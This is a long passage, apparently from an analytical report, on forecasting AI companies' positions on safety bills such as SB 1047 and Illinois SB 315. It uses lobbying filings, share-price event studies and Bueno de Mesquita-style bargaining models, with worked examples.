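Because there are only a few frontier developers, miscoding one firm's position can badly distort an analysis. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) has an appendix table of supporters and opponents of SB 1047 that lists OpenAI as a supporter. OpenAI opposed the bill, according to news reports from August 2024, so the entry is almost certainly wrong. One possible cause is that some employees of AI companies publicly backed the bill. The table also misnames the bill's author, Scott Wiener, as Anthony Wiener, although the main text gets his first name right.

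The appendix lists OpenAI and Anthropic as in favour and Google and Meta as against. The apparent pattern, that companies whose main business is AI welcome strict rules while older technology companies resist them, depends on OpenAI's entry. Moving OpenAI to the other column would leave Anthropic as the only one of the four in favour, and even Anthropic's entry is debatable because its last letter on the bill stopped short of supporting it.

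The mistake also changes forecasts. On the rough scale used earlier, SB 1047 sat at 65 with a cut-point of 32.5, so a supporter's ideal point should be above 32.5. A forecaster who trusted the appendix would place OpenAI there and predict that it would support a new bill at 60, where the cut-point is 30. With the correct entry, OpenAI's ideal point is below 32.5, and its support for Illinois's SB 315 puts it above 20. That range includes points on both sides of 30, so the forecaster shouldn't be confident in either prediction.

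Later researchers and language models that search the web may copy the entry. If three datasets took it from the same appendix, they would look like three sources in agreement. The best protection is to record, for each entry, the document, its date and the version of the bill it addresses, so that the next person can check the company's own words. If a coder is right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in the 26 known positions from the earlier comparison of developers is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. Clinton and colleagues had more than 400,000 votes, so a few wrong ones would hardly have mattered.

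### What federal lobbying filings contain

Organisations that employ lobbyists in Washington have to file a report every quarter. It gives their total spending on federal lobbying to the nearest $10,000, the general subjects and specific issues they lobbied on (often with the names of bills), the parts of government the lobbyists contacted and the lobbyists' names. The law doesn't require them to state which side they took or how much they spent on each bill.

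In the second quarter of 2025, while Congress was debating the ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying, up from $360,000 the quarter before. It lobbied on the bill's AI provisions, competition with China and export controls, according to Axios (2025). The filing alone doesn't show that Anthropic opposed the ban, or how much of the extra $550,000 it spent on that fight. The information also came too late for a forecast, because Axios reported it on July 22, three weeks after the Senate had voted to remove the ban.

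Researchers sometimes assume how a filing's total was divided among issues. congress.wiki, a site that tracks lobbying, splits each total evenly, though one issue may get most of the money. Spotlight PA (2026) found that Google's $3.4m filing for late 2025 mentioned data centers only once, and the filing doesn't show whether Google spent a few thousand dollars or a million lobbying on them. Suppose a company spends $1m on a bill, but an even split assigns the bill $100,000. With the earlier formula S = 2√e / k and k = 0.00002, the company's estimated stake falls from $100m to about $32m.

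All three AI companies in the table below reached new highs in the third quarter of 2026. The figures are in millions of dollars and come from the companies' filings, as reported by news outlets and LegiList, which collects the filings.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1.56 | 1.02 | under 2 |
| April to June | 1.97 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| July to September | 2.11 | 1.53 | 2.15 |

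OpenAI's first-quarter figure is its half-year total of $2.22m (Golem) minus its second-quarter figure (Quartz, 2026). Larger companies still spend more on lobbying. Google regularly reports over $3m a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published a higher total in October 2026. It counted about $7.5m for the three companies in the third quarter, whereas their own filings add up to $5.79m. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses the tax law's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's. Nvidia's total therefore shouldn't be compared too closely with the others, but the definitions can't explain the gap, since the three reported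 totals add up to $5.79m whichever method produced them.

POGO more likely added the reports that outside lobbying firms file for the same clients. Infobae also gives Nvidia a total of $6.04m for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the second and third quarters in the table leaves $2.64m for the first, but UA.News reports that Nvidia had never spent more than $2m in a quarter before the summer. So the total probably includes something besides Nvidia's own filings. If POGO did add the outside firms' reports, it may have counted some money twice, because a company with its own lobbyists has to include what it pays outside firms in its own reports.

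The same problem affects older figures. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending for the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1m, but the company's filing puts it at $840,000. Amended filings can also lead to double counting. Anthropic later amended one filing from $910,000 to $920,000, and LegiList shows both versions, so adding up every row for 2025 gives $4.04m instead of $3.13m.

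POGO's count rose by 23% from the second quarter to the third, while the companies' own filings rose by 31%. A forecaster comparing quarters should therefore use the same counting method throughout.

This spending can't all be counted as resistance to regulation. Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation, but the filings don't support that. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in every quarter of 2026, and it endorsed both SB 53 and Illinois's audits. Some of its money may have gone on supporting rules, and some certainly went on other subjects, including children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centers' electricity. Exame cautions that an issue's presence in a filing isn't enough to identify support or opposition.

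These filings are especially useful because private companies have to submit them too. But they cover only federal lobbying, and most of the safety laws discussed so far came from states, which have their own disclosure rules. They also don't show what a trade association spent on behalf of any one member. A sudden rise in a company's spending is probably a sign that something in Washington matters more to it than before, but a forecaster needs other evidence to identify what it is.

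### Share prices

Share prices come closest to measuring a stake in dollars. An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value:

1. Find the day on which investors learned something new about the rule, such as an unexpected vote.
2. Use earlier data to estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market.
3. Subtract the return that this pattern predicts for the day from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
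4. Multiply the abnormal return by the company's market value.
5. Divide the result by the change in the probability that the rule will take effect.

Suppose a company is worth $50bn and its shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. The market rises by 0.5% on the day of a vote, so the shares should rise by 0.6%. If they fall by 0.4% instead, the abnormal return is −1.0%, or −$500m. If the vote raised the bill's chances from 40% to 60%, the company's stake in the bill is −$500m / 0.2 = −$2.5bn. Without dividing by 0.2, the stake would look only a fifth as large.

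The last step is usually the hardest, because nobody knows exactly what investors expected before and after the vote. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, used a prediction market to estimate these expectations. They studied the Waxman-Markey bill, the plan to cap US carbon emissions that Kennard also used. Traders could buy a contract that paid a fixed sum if the US adopted such a system by a certain date. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 40 cents, its price implies a roughly 40% chance of adoption.

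That gives a probability for every trading day and not just for days with a vote. In its simplest form, the method fits

company's return = a + b × market return + g × change in probability + noise.

The coefficient g estimates how much the company's value would change if the bill went from impossible to certain. A company with a g of −0.05 would lose 5% of its value. Investors expect companies with a positive g to gain from the bill, whatever those companies said in public. These estimates have a considerable advantage over public statements because investors lose money when they guess wrong.

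Meng and Rode then compared these gains and losses with what companies spent on lobbying. They estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, partly because expected losers lobbied more effectively than expected winners. That figure depends on a model of how lobbying works as well as on share prices, so it is less certain than the estimates of who would win and lose. Those estimates are also uncertain, because prediction markets can have little trading and because news about the economy can move both share prices and the bill's chances on the same day.

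The method is mostly unusable for the companies that matter most in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. Neither had listed by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, and a column that month, Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, mentioned reports that OpenAI might delay its listing indefinitely. Private funding rounds put a value on these companies, but the rounds are months apart, and much besides one bill changes in between. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in 2026, but their price also depends on its rocket and satellite businesses.

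Google's parent company and Meta have had traded shares for years, but they are so big that normal movements in their share prices can hide the effect of a safety law. Suppose a company is worth $3tn and its abnormal return typically varies by 1.5%, or $45bn, from day to day. By the usual statistical standard, an effect has to be about twice that size, or $90bn, to be distinguishable from noise in one day's data. If a law would cost the company $10bn and its chance of passing rose by 50 percentage points in a day, the company's value should fall by only $5bn. Detecting that effect would take more than 300 such days. Nvidia was worth about $6tn in October 2026, so its threshold would be twice as high.

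Event studies can be even harder to interpret when a decision comes while markets are closed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on a Sunday, so Monday's share prices also reflected other news from the weekend. Event studies may work better for smaller listed companies that depend on one AI product, but few of those companies train frontier models.

### Official estimates of compliance costs

Governments often estimate what a rule will cost before they adopt it. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verifying compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

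Such figures are available early and don't depend on a company's willingness to speak. But they estimate the cost for an average product, and a forecaster needs the cost to a particular developer. The Commission's estimate also predates ChatGPT and the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it is little use for estimating the costs to OpenAI or Google. In California, the analyses used to decide which expensive bills go to the suspense file estimate the cost to the state rather than to developers.

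These estimates could be too high or too low. Officials often get their data from the companies they plan to regulate, which have a reason to exaggerate the costs, but an estimate of staff time and paperwork leaves out delay and legal liability. Such an estimate can help a forecaster guess how much a company will complain about a requirement. It is a poor guide to which side the company will take, because it also omits the fallback outcome and the effect on rivals.

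### Interviews and documents that companies didn't publish

A lot of influence leaves no record in any of these sources. Wei and colleagues asked their 17 AI policy experts how companies try to shape US policy. The most common answer, in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen experts mentioned advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned managing the information that reaches policymakers. The industry's prestige and its influence over the media each came up in seven interviews.

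Lobbying filings are likely to show only the advocacy, and only part of it. A company that pays for a university research programme doesn't have to report the money as lobbying, even if the research later helps persuade a legislator that a rule is premature. It also doesn't register a position on a bill that nobody introduced because the idea had already lost favour. A forecaster who looks only at filings will miss this resistance and tend to underestimate how much a company cared.

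The interviews are better at showing that these channels exist than at measuring them. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting, for example, don't show that companies use it more than lobbying or that it works better. The answers also describe the industry from outside. Interviews with insiders can reveal more, such as the private support for methane limits that Drahos found at a few oil and gas companies. Researchers who study EU lawmaking use interviews more systematically by asking experts to place each stakeholder on a numerical scale.

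Memory and self-interest distort interviews, whereas a document, such as the OpenAI paper on the AI Act that Perrigo obtained, shows what a company wrote at the time. Freedom of information laws generally apply to governments, not private companies, so a request can uncover a company's letter to an official but not its own estimate of what a rule would cost it. Even comments meant for the public sometimes require a request, and Tran and colleagues had to file one to get 146 of the comments they studied.

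A leaked internal estimate could be the best evidence, because a company has little reason to mislead itself. But leaks are rare, and they come from companies that journalists already follow or whose employees are unhappy. They also tend to come late. Perrigo, for example, published OpenAI's paper nine months after the company sent it. Leaked documents are more useful for correcting the record of a company's past behavior than for forecasting its response to the bill they concern.

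### What each source can show

A forecaster will usually have to combine sources, for example by using a firm's registered position to identify which side it is on and several quarters of filings to measure how its effort has changed. For OpenAI and Anthropic, no combination yet gives a dollar estimate of the firm's stake that deserves much confidence.

| Source | Direction | Size of the stake | Timing | Private companies |
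|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered positions | yes | no | before hearings and votes, though lists can be out of date | if they register |
| Public comments | usually, after coding | no, but they show which clauses matter | before a rule is final | if they comment |
| Lobbying disclosures | no | rough guide to total effort | about three weeks after each quarter | yes |
| Share prices | yes, if the effect is large | yes, in dollars | same day | no |
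| Official cost estimates | weak hint | average compliance cost only | usually with the proposal | only as part of an average |
| Interviews | yes, sometimes including private views | rough impressions | often months or years later | if people will talk |
| Requested or leaked documents | yes | occasionally | unpredictable, often too late | yes, but few cases |

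## Bargaining models built from position, salience and capability

Bargaining models describe each stakeholder with three numbers: its position on a scale of possible outcomes, its salience and its capability. They don't require an estimate of what a rule is worth to a company in dollars. No public source lists the three numbers. The easiest way to get them is to interview people who know the subject, according to Wise, Lester and Efird (2015), in *An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)*. A model then combines the numbers to predict an outcome, and some models also predict which stakeholders will change their positions during the bargaining.

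### The weighted mean and the weighted median

The simplest models multiply each stakeholder's capability by its salience to get a weight. A rich company that barely cares about an issue can then have the same weight as a small group that cares a great deal.

In 1994 the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita published data on a dispute among European governments over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (Scholz, Calbert and Smith, 2011) reprints his figures for ten states. The last column below is capability multiplied by salience.

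| State | Position (years) | Capability | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 0.16 | 80 | 12.8 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.08 | 80 | 6.4 |
| Denmark | 4 | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Greece | 7 | 0.08 | 70 | 5.6 |
| Belgium | 7 | 0.08 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Ireland | 7 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| UK | 10 | 0.16 | 90 | 14.4 |
| France | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 |
| Italy | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 |

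The states at 4 years have a combined weight of 24.8, those at 7 have 9.3 and those at 10 have 33.6, for a total of 67.7. The weighted mean is therefore

(24.8 × 4 + 9.3 × 7 + 33.6 × 10) / 67.7 = 7.4 years.

The weighted median is the position at which the weights, added up from the low end of the scale, pass half the total, which is 33.85. The sum is still below that after the states at 4 years, but adding those at 7 brings it to 34.1, so the median is 7 years. This position would also win a weighted vote against either alternative, beating 4 years by 42.9 to 24.8 but 10 years by only 34.1 to 33.6.

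That second margin is tiny. If the UK's salience were 94 instead of 90, the states at 10 years would hold just over half the total weight, and the median would jump from 7 to 10, while the mean would rise only from 7.39 to 7.41. No expert could reliably tell a salience of 90 from one of 94, so a forecaster who uses the median should check how small a change in the inputs would shift it.

The governments settled on a delay of 8.833 years. The mean was too low by about 1.4 years and the median by 1.8 years. The median could not have been exactly right, because it always falls on a position that some state holds, and none held 8.833 years.

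The weighted mean is simple and has a theoretical justification. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of all the parties' gains over having no agreement. *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions* (Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, 2004) explains that the political scientist Christopher Achen showed that the weighted mean roughly matches this solution when all the parties think failing to agree would be far worse than any deal.

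That condition may hold for European governments that need a common rule, but it often fails for AI safety bills. The companies that opposed SB 1047 were happy to have no agreement. The mean outcome can also be misleading when a bill might not pass. If a bill at 60 on the stringency scale has an even chance of passing, the average outcome is 30, but the actual outcome will be either 60 or 0.

### The challenge model

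Averages leave out how stakeholders put pressure on each other. Bueno de Mesquita developed a model of that pressure in the early 1980s. He calls it the expected utility model, while others call it the challenge model. It uses the same three numbers, and each round has four steps:

1. For every pair of stakeholders, estimate the chance that each would win a contest with the other.
2. Work out whether each would do better by challenging the other or by waiting.
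3. Use the two answers to decide what each would offer or concede.
4. Let each stakeholder accept one of the offers it has received and move to its new position.

The chance of winning depends on third parties. Suppose the UK challenges Germany to accept 10 years instead of 4. Every state supports whichever position is closer to its own, and its support counts in proportion to its weight and to how much closer that position is. The three states at 7 years are equally far from both, so they drop out. The other states are all six years closer to one side than to the other, so the sixes cancel and the UK's chance of winning is

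33.6 / (33.6 + 24.8) = 33.6 / 58.4, or about 0.58.

The UK then compares a challenge with waiting. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, gives the two formulas, which in slightly simplified notation are

EU(challenge) = S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win)

EU(wait) = Q × U(same) + (1 − Q) × [T × U(better) + (1 − T) × U(worse)].

EU is expected utility, the average value of an action to the challenger. The other symbols are:

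- S is the rival's salience, written as a fraction. It serves as the probability that the rival resists. If the rival doesn't resist, the challenger wins without a contest.
- P is the challenger's chance of winning if the rival resists.
- U(win) is the value to the challenger of the rival adopting its position, and U(lose) is the value of having to adopt the rival's.
- Q is the probability that the rival stays where it is if the challenger leaves it alone, and U(same) is the value of that.
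- T is the probability that a rival who moves without being challenged makes the challenger better off. U(better) and U(worse) are the values of a helpful and an unhelpful move.

Bueno de Mesquita assumes that a rival that moves unprompted will move towards the weighted median. If the median lies between the rival and the challenger, this move brings the rival closer to the challenger, so T is 1.

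Scholz and colleagues' version puts values on these outcomes. For two states at opposite ends of the scale, winning is worth 2 and losing is worth −2. If neither state is especially cautious or bold, no change is worth 0. Germany's salience is 0.8, so the UK's expected utility from a challenge is

0.8 × (0.575 × 2 − 0.425 × 2) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.64.

Germany has only a 0.425 chance of winning against the UK, which resists with probability 0.9. Germany's expected utility from a challenge is −0.07. If Q is 1, waiting is worth 0 to both, so challenging is better than waiting only for the UK.

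If both sides expect to gain from a challenge, they fight, and the side that expects to gain more has the advantage. If both expect to lose, nothing happens. If only one expects to gain, the other gives way. It concedes everything if it expects to lose more than the challenger expects to gain, and otherwise offers a compromise.

Germany's expected loss is the smaller number here, so it offers a compromise. The size of its concession is the distance between the two states multiplied by the ratio of Germany's expected loss to the UK's expected gain:

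6 × 0.071 / 0.641 = 0.7 years.

Germany would therefore offer to move from 4 years to about 4.7. Oddly, under this rule Germany would concede less if the UK expected to gain more from a challenge while Germany's expected loss stayed the same.

A state that receives several offers accepts the one whose proposer is best able to enforce it. If the proposers are equally able, it accepts the offer that changes its position least. The next round starts from the new positions, and the process stops when further bargaining is no longer worthwhile. Arregui and colleagues report that this usually takes about three rounds.

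The model also adjusts for attitudes to risk, which Bueno de Mesquita infers from stakeholders' positions. If a stakeholder's position gives its rivals little to gain by challenging it, he treats the stakeholder as cautious. With the most cautious attitude the model allows, the UK would value no change at 1 instead of 0, so it would wait, because a challenge is worth only 0.64. It would be even keener to challenge with the boldest attitude, which would lower the value of no change to −0.83.

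This inference is doubtful for AI companies. A developer may hold a moderate position because its founders believe in it, and still be willing to take large risks in a dispute.

### Reconstructing the unpublished code

Bueno de Mesquita hasn't published the code for the challenge model, because his former firm owns it. He told the New York Times that his papers contain enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence science organisation, tried this using publications from 1980 onwards.

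The researchers found that the papers disagreed. A 1997 article that looked like the clearest account reverses two subscripts in the formula for attitudes to risk, compared with a 1985 article. It also converts the result in a way that doesn't fit the range of values it has to cover. Some papers leave symbols undefined, so the researchers had to work out what T meant. They also changed the published formula for the value of an unprompted move because they thought it contained an error.

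Scholz and colleagues tested their version on the car-emissions data. Bueno de Mesquita had published graphs showing which states would gain by challenging Belgium, France and the Netherlands, and which states each of those three would gain by challenging. For Belgium and France, the reconstruction put every state in the correct quarter of the graph. They calculate that random placement would do this for one graph about four times in a million. Random placement is an easy standard to beat, though, because any sensible reading of the formulas would separate strong states from weak ones. The published graph for the Netherlands didn't match their results for that country but did match their results for Luxembourg, so they concluded that the published graph was wrong.

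The predicted delays are a harder test. Bueno de Mesquita's model predicted a delay of 8.35 years after a short negotiation, rising to 9.05 years and staying there if the governments were willing to keep negotiating. Both figures are closer to the actual delay of 8.833 years than the simple mean or median. The reconstruction gave the following values.

| Round | Weighted median (years) | Mean (years) |
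|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The median after the first round is close to the published forecast, but after the second it is almost a year too high. It then seems to settle for four rounds before moving again. Scholz and colleagues see nothing in the method that would make it settle permanently. Depending on when they stopped, a forecaster could therefore get anything from 7.4 to 9.9 years on a scale that runs only from 4 to 10.

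The results also depend heavily on Q, the probability that a rival keeps its current position. Bueno de Mesquita set Q to 1 in one paper and 0.5 in others. Scholz and colleagues set it to 1 to reproduce the car-emissions results, and found that changing it to 0.5 moved Greece and Belgium to different quadrants of the Dutch graph.

The contest between the UK and Germany shows how much the value of Q, which nobody measured, can matter. If Q is 0.5, each country has an even chance that the other will move halfway towards it, to 7 years, without a challenge. If that move is worth 1, half as much as winning outright, waiting is worth 0.5 to each. The UK's net gain from a challenge then falls from 0.64 to 0.14, and Germany's net loss grows from 0.07 to 0.57. Germany's loss is now larger than the UK's gain, so under the rules Germany gives up completely and moves six years instead of 0.7.

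The reconstruction also failed on a problem from the 1997 article. Scholz and colleagues got results very different from Bueno de Mesquita's, whichever value of Q they used. They may have misread the model, or the published description may have left out a step. They concluded that it was too early to build software on the model, and a journal version of their paper repeats the concerns about sensitivity and whether the results settle.

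Forecasters who want code they can inspect can instead use KTAB, an open-source toolkit that Wise and colleagues introduced at a Saudi energy research centre. Its models belong to the same family as Bueno de Mesquita's, but its designers did not try to recreate his. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) applies KTAB to the reform of state-owned energy companies.

### What the 2011 model adds

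Bueno de Mesquita has since built a more complicated model and offers several versions of the software online. The new model adds a fourth number for each stakeholder, called resolve. A higher score means less resolve. A stakeholder at 0 won't accept any compromise, while one at 100 cares so much about reaching an agreement that it would accept any outcome.

In the new model, stakeholders are also unsure what their rivals are like. A hawk would rather coerce a rival than compromise, even at some loss to itself, while a dove would rather compromise. A retaliatory stakeholder fights back when someone coerces it, while a pacific one gives in to avoid further losses. Each stakeholder starts by assuming a 50% chance that a rival is a hawk and a 50% chance that it is retaliatory, then updates these beliefs as the others act.

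Coercion has four costs in the model:

- the cost of making a threat
- the extra cost to the threatener if the rival resists
- the cost to the rival of resisting
- the cost to the rival of giving in.

Suppose a trade association is deciding whether to threaten a bill's sponsor with an expensive campaign. It values the sponsor giving in at 0.8, a fight at 0.4 and a compromise at 0.5. Making the threat costs 0.1, and meeting resistance costs another 0.3. If the association thinks there is a 50% chance that the sponsor will fight back, the threat is worth

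0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35,

so it does better by offering a compromise. If it comes to think that the chance is only 20%, the threat is worth 0.56 and it goes ahead. A sponsor with a reputation for fighting back may therefore face fewer threats, even if no campaign ever takes place.

Stakeholders can also propose positions between their own and a rival's, whereas a challenger in the old model could only demand that the rival adopt the challenger's position. They choose proposals that leave the rival no better off coercing them than settling. A proposal is credible if the rival would give in to coercion, or if the proposed move is smaller than a limit set by the rival's resolve score. Each stakeholder then moves to the weighted mean of the credible proposals it has received. To predict the outcome of a round, the model takes the weighted mean of all credible proposals,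 instead of stated positions, and averages it with the means from the rounds before and after.

The model uses game theory for the core of each contest, in which two stakeholders choose their best actions given their beliefs and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges filling in the rest with what he calls heuristic rules. These set the size of the four costs and how position, salience, capability and resolve change between rounds. They also end the game when the average stakeholder expects to be worse off in the next round.

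To keep the calculations manageable, he also assumed that stakeholders look only one round ahead and meet in pairs. Ten stakeholders produce 90 contests per round, because he counts A against B separately from B against A.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks other people's rules would probably be as sensible as his, and he left testing how much the rules matter to future work. He did try removing the uncertainty about rivals' costs, and the forecasts became less accurate. That is a good reason to keep the uncertainty, but it also means that the model's successes can't all count as evidence for the game theory.

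Expert estimates of resolve, the new input, are also hard to get. In his tests on EU decisions, he had them for only nine issues and gave everyone a score of 50 on the other 162.

### Trading support across issues

Both of Bueno de Mesquita's models treat one issue at a time. In the exchange model, which the sociologist Frans Stokman developed with Reinier van Oosten, stakeholders trade support on one issue for support on another. The expected outcome on each issue is the weighted mean. Two stakeholders can trade if they are on opposite sides of the expected outcome on both issues and differ in which issue they care about more.

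Suppose a developer and a consumer group disagree about audits and liability in an AI bill. The developer's position is 0 on both issues and the group's is 100. Each has a capability of 20. The developer's salience is 0.9 for liability and 0.3 for audits, and the group's is 0.3 for liability and 0.9 for audits. The weights of all the stakeholders add up to 100 on each issue.

The developer's weight on audits is 20 × 0.3 = 6. If it moves from 0 to 100 on audits, the expected outcome on audits rises by 6 × 100 / 100 = 6 points. In return, the group moves from 100 to 0 on liability, which lowers the expected outcome there by 6 points. Each side gains six points on the issue it cares about and loses six on the other:

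0.9 × 6 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.6.

Both sides are better off, but a stakeholder that wanted strict liability and light audits loses six points on both issues with no say in the trade. In a less symmetrical trade, one side moves all the way and the other moves just far enough to make their gains equal.

Stakeholders make the most beneficial trades first, and these are binding for the rest of the round. They start the next round somewhere between their old positions and the ones they traded to. The more they care about an issue, the closer they stay to their old position on it.

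Arregui and colleagues applied the exchange model to the EU's 2001 tobacco directive. One dispute was over banning terms such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette packets, with countries' positions placed on a scale from 0 to 100. The model predicted that France would soften its position from 100 to 80 as part of a trade with Portugal over the disclosure of ingredients, and France did end at 80. But the model also predicted that Portugal would move only from 25 to 30, and Portugal ended at 80 too. The correct prediction for France is therefore weak evidence that the trade took place.

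### Proposals, vetoes and the fallback outcome

Procedural models start from an institution's rules about who may make a proposal, who can block it, and what happens if they do. In these models, stakeholders without a formal role matter only if they change what those with one want or expect.

For example, SB 53 sits at 25 and SB 1047 at 65 on the rough scale of stringency used earlier, with no law at 0. Suppose Newsom's ideal point is g. He prefers a bill to no law if the bill is closer to g than 0 is, so he signs anything below 2g. He signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047, which implies that 2g is between 25 and 65. If g is 25, a legislature that wants the strictest possible law should send him a bill just under 50, because he would veto a bill at 65 and leave it with no law.

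Now suppose that a national law at 15 would apply if the governor vetoed the bill. That law is only ten points from his ideal, so he would reject anything above 35. The closer the alternative is to his ideal, the fewer bills he will accept. A company could therefore weaken a state bill by persuading the governor that a national law close to his ideal was coming, without changing his views on AI.

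A weighted mean would not capture Newsom's veto power. Even if it gave him a large weight, many determined stakeholders could still outweigh him. In reality, they could do that only if two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

Procedural models have the opposite weakness, because they take everyone's preferences as given. Arregui and colleagues suggest dividing the process into two stages. Stakeholders first bargain and change their positions, and formal rules then turn the final positions into a decision. During the bargaining, the rules mainly affect whose support is worth seeking. In the 28 EU proposals that Arregui and colleagues studied, stakeholders' final positions differed from their initial ones about half the time.

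### When each model should fit

The weighted mean should work best when everyone needs some agreement and the norm is to accommodate all sides. The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The AI Act was already law, so companies and officials both had reason to want a usable code.

The challenge model and its successor suit disputes in which someone can make a credible threat, such as the White House's intervention in Utah. Bueno de Mesquita doesn't expect them to work as well when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and trade votes. State legislators do this all the time, though the companies that lobby them may not.

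The exchange model needs at least two issues and stakeholders who rank them differently. It would probably suit a federal AI law better than a state transparency bill, since members of Congress could trade preemption of state laws for audits. A procedural model should do best when one person's refusal can be final, as with a governor's veto near the end of a session.

The EU evidence is only of limited help in choosing a model. When Arregui and colleagues predicted stakeholders' final positions, the challenge model did best on agriculture, the exchange model did best where the European Parliament was only consulted, and the weighted mean did best where the Parliament had to approve the law. It isn't obvious why a model of threats should suit farming, so extending these patterns to AI would be risky.

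### The inputs for one AI bill

Wise and colleagues describe how to prepare the data. The question has to be narrow enough for an expert to place every stakeholder on the scale without saying "it depends". The expert then describes what 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 would mean in practice. Equal distances should have roughly equal consequences, so moving from 25 to 50 should matter about as much as moving from 50 to 75. The stringency scale used here probably fails that test, because some developers mind liability much more than audits.

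A stakeholder's position should be the one it argues for at the start, not the one the expert expects it to settle on. Each stakeholder also has to act as a unit. If an organisation's members favour different positions, the forecaster should list them separately.

Wise and colleagues consider capability the hardest number to set because stakeholders' scores have to be additive. If two stakeholders score 30 each, they should together be able to block one that scores 60.

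The table below applies this to Illinois's SB 315 in mid-May 2026, on a scale where no law is 0 and the bill is 40. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Stakeholder | Position | Salience | Capability | Basis for the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill's sponsors | 40 | 80 | 100 | the bill's text |
| Governor Pritzker | 30 | 40 | 90 | guess |
| OpenAI | 40 | 70 | 40 | endorsed the bill |
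| Anthropic | 40 | 70 | 30 | endorsed the bill |
| TechNet, including Google | 25 | 60 | 40 | objected to the audits, so probably near SB 53 |
| Meta | 15 | 30 | 40 | guess |
| White House | 0 | 20 | 60 | guess from its letter on Utah's bill |

Only four of the 21 numbers have direct evidence behind them. The other three positions are guesses, and so are all the salience and capability figures. Google doesn't have its own row because TechNet represents it, and listing both could count its influence twice. The capability scores imply that OpenAI and the White House would exactly match the sponsors if both tried as hard as they could, which few experts would be comfortable defending.

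These numbers give a weighted mean of 33 and a weighted median of 40. The law ended up at 40, but this isn't evidence for the model, because anyone who picks the inputs after the event can make the median match. The effect of one guess is more informative. Suppose the White House had cared about Illinois as much as it apparently did about Utah. If its salience rises from 20 to 80, the mean falls to 28 and the median stays at 40. At 100, the mean falls to 27 and the median drops to 30.

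Public records could replace some of the guesses. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds profiles of the stakeholders in AI policy from legislative records, lobbying disclosures, company filings and other documents. It uses only evidence from before each decision, as a forecaster should. But the records were sparse, with an average of 3.2 from before 2024 for each stakeholder type, until grouping stakeholders by function raised the average to 63.9. Such broad groups might show how developers in general respond to audits, but not how Anthropic's response would differ from Meta's. The benchmark also tests whether a model can predict who a policy affects and whether it helps or harms them. These effects are easier to check against records than salience or capability.

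When inputs are uncertain, Bueno de Mesquita runs his models many times with slightly different values and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. A forecaster could do the same for SB 315 by varying the White House's salience between 10 and 100. The range would still be too narrow if the table left out an important stakeholder. Many forecasters would probably have left the White House out of a table about a state bill before it sent its letter to Utah in February 2026.

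## How accurate the bargaining models have been

The best-known claim about these models is that they are right about 90% of the time. According to Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game*, the person who introduced Bruce Bueno de Mesquita at a public talk repeated this claim and counted the CIA among his fans. Some evidence supports the claim, but most of that evidence concerns questions unlike those AI regulation raises.

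### The CIA's evaluation

The 90% figure comes from Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst and intelligence officer at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. His evaluations covered more than 1,700 cases in which the CIA had used the challenge model, the older of Bueno de Mesquita's two models. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that the figure's meaning is less clear than he would like, because most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

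Feder called a forecast "on target" if it was close to the outcome and a "bull's eye" if it was exactly right.

| | Challenge model | Experts who supplied its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| On target | about 90% | about 90% |
| Bull's eye | about 60% | about 30% |

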